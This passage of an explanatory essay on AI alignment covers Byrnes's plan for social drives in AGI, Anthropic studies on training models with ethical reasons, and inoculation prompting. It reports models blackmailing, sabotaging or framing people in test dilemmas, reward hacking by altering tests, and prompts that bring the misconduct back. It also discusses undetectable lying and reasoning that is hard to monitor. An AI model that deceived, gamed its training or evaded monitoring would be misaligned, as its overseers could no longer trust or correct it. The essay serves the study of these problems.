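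The weak step is from wanting to know the truth to wanting to tell it, since a con man also wants accurate information. Byrnes accepts that a dislike of confusion achieves nothing by itself, because any capable agent has a reason to avoid confusion. He used to think the link between wanting to know the truth and wanting to tell it depended on people assuming that others share their tastes, but an intelligent AGI would soon discover that this assumption is false. He now suspects the link comes from "some kind of cross-talk between different thoughts", which might last longer, but he is unsure of the details.

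He would also give the AGI Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. He thinks a superintelligence with only this drive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by leading the AGI to respect what people want and take pride in following their norms. He would leave out the human drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

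To build the drives, the programmers would first need to find the AGI's concepts of human emotions, perhaps by letting it watch many videos and then searching its internal model. Detectors for human faces and speech would help direct its attention to people. The AGI would then talk with live people, whose reactions would trigger the reward. Unlike the parents of teenagers, the programmers could choose whose approval counts.

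### Difficulties with built-in drives

Byrnes describes several ways the plan could fail. If the detectors respond to too few things, the AGI may treat people as callously as people treat bacteria. If they respond to too many, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy Reward could also be so strong that it overrides everything else, or so weak that it does nothing. He reasons that some setting in between must work, but doesn't know what it is.

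He spent the most time on whether the drives would still work in an AGI far more powerful than the people around it. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might devise lies so safe that it wouldn't imagine being caught, and then nothing would hold it back.

When he looked more closely, he found that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but hardly worries about disagreeing with people in public, even though he knows it will annoy them. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct. He thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way.

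This is one man's account of his own mind, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most people. He has also never had the power to lie with no risk of being caught. The plan has no experimental support so far, because the kind of AGI it requires doesn't exist. Byrnes says only that it might work, and he thinks the scenario as a whole would more likely than not end in human extinction.

If the plan failed in the way he fears, the AGI would comply instrumentally, like Ben, who waits at the light to impress a stranger. If it worked, the AGI would be more like David, who waits even when he is alone. Testers could try to tell the two apart by asking the AGI a question whose true answer Hugh would dislike and could never check. Fear of exposure would not stop the AGI from lying, and wanting Hugh's approval would give it a reason to lie, but pride in honesty would give it a reason to tell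 the truth. The test would be difficult to run because the testers would know the right answer, and the AGI would have to believe that nobody did.

### Training a model on reasons

Developers can write down why an act is wrong and train a language model on the explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on good behaviour alone. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller Claude model. Their main tests were three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

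The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Surprisingly, this only cut misconduct from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving the assistant an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. The most effective instruction told the assistant to think carefully about its role, work openly within society's rules and norms, and oppose deception. The assistant still resisted the temptation in every example, but it more often explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Training on these examples cut misconduct to about 3%.

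In another set of examples, the user faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a norm to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave advice. These examples were much less like the tests, where the assistant has to act for itself, but they worked just as well with far less text. The table measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Examples used in training | Tokens | Misconduct |
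|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant also gives ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%.

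Training on the advice also did more to improve behaviour outside the three dilemmas. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice misbehaved least overall, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. Anthropic had already seen this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on cases like the test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

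### Why the dilemmas brought out misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. When a prompt placed it in a fictional office with access to email, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that a model continues patterns and that the prompt helps determine which pattern it continues.

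The researchers therefore tried to change how models predict an AI will behave by training them on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism and narrated their thoughts. The researchers don't know whether those details mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

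In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that such reading matters. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification they had read about, so the examples alone evidently did not determine which values the models learned.

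It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. The replies with reasons were also more thoughtful in general, and rewriting the advice could have improved it in several ways. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

### Whether the effect lasts and spreads

Byrnes predicts that reinforcement learning will gradually override good behaviour that a model has copied. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and behaviour kept improving. But this was a weak test of his prediction, because they chose training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Byrnes is worried about tasks that reward deceit. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating.

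By May 2026, Anthropic had used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the company's tests. Anthropic probably trained Mythos 5, released the following month, in the same way, but it still attacked a real person's software project in July.

Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results from Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that the effects of some training data carry over better than others in a limited set of mostly artificial situations. A method's effects can carry over from advice-giving to a scenario set in a fictional office but not to a long hacking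 exercise.

Training on reasons is meant to produce an internalised norm, and there is some evidence that its effect goes beyond memorisation. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. However, the models, even Opus 4.5, answered differently when the researchers asked "What do you think?" than when they asked what Claude thinks. A model that can describe Claude's values without stating them as its own resembles Hart's observer, who can describe the drivers' rule without accepting it.

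Researchers could test whether a model has internalised a reason by changing the facts the reason depends on. Suppose a model refuses to share a colleague's medical details, citing her privacy. If privacy is why it refuses, it should share the details once she asks it to, and it should protect other private information that never appeared in training. A model that had learned only to refuse requests about medical details would still refuse after she asked, and would not protect the other information.

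Researchers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to settle the question. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity.

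### Describing a breach as permitted

Developers also need a way to deal with training that accidentally rewards cheating. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the training measures success, for example by altering the tests a program must pass. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to reward hack can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. They also found that this happened less when the training prompt described the cheating as permitted.

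If the prompt allows a hack, a model can learn to perform it without also learning to act like someone who breaks rules. Similarly, an employee who takes a laptop home with permission doesn't learn to think of herself as a thief, even though a thief would do the same thing.

Researchers call the general technique inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which normally makes them misbehave more widely. The training prompt told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without that prompt, the trained model very rarely showed the wider misconduct. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they already bring out the bad behaviour strongly before training. When the instruction alone makes the model cheat, its predictions already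 match the examples, so there is little pressure to change how it behaves without the instruction.

According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives only partial protection against reward hacking. It doesn't give a model a new reason to comply. At best it keeps training from weakening whatever already made the model behave well, whether an internalised norm or something else.

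The trained model can also still behave badly. Tan and colleagues easily brought the bad behaviour back by telling the model "You are evil". The prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" each brought back some of it. A model that had learned only what the training prompt permitted should not have misbehaved when told that it writes secure code. This model seems to have learned partly to associate misconduct with certain words, so developers would need to test it with many harmless prompts that resemble the one used in training.
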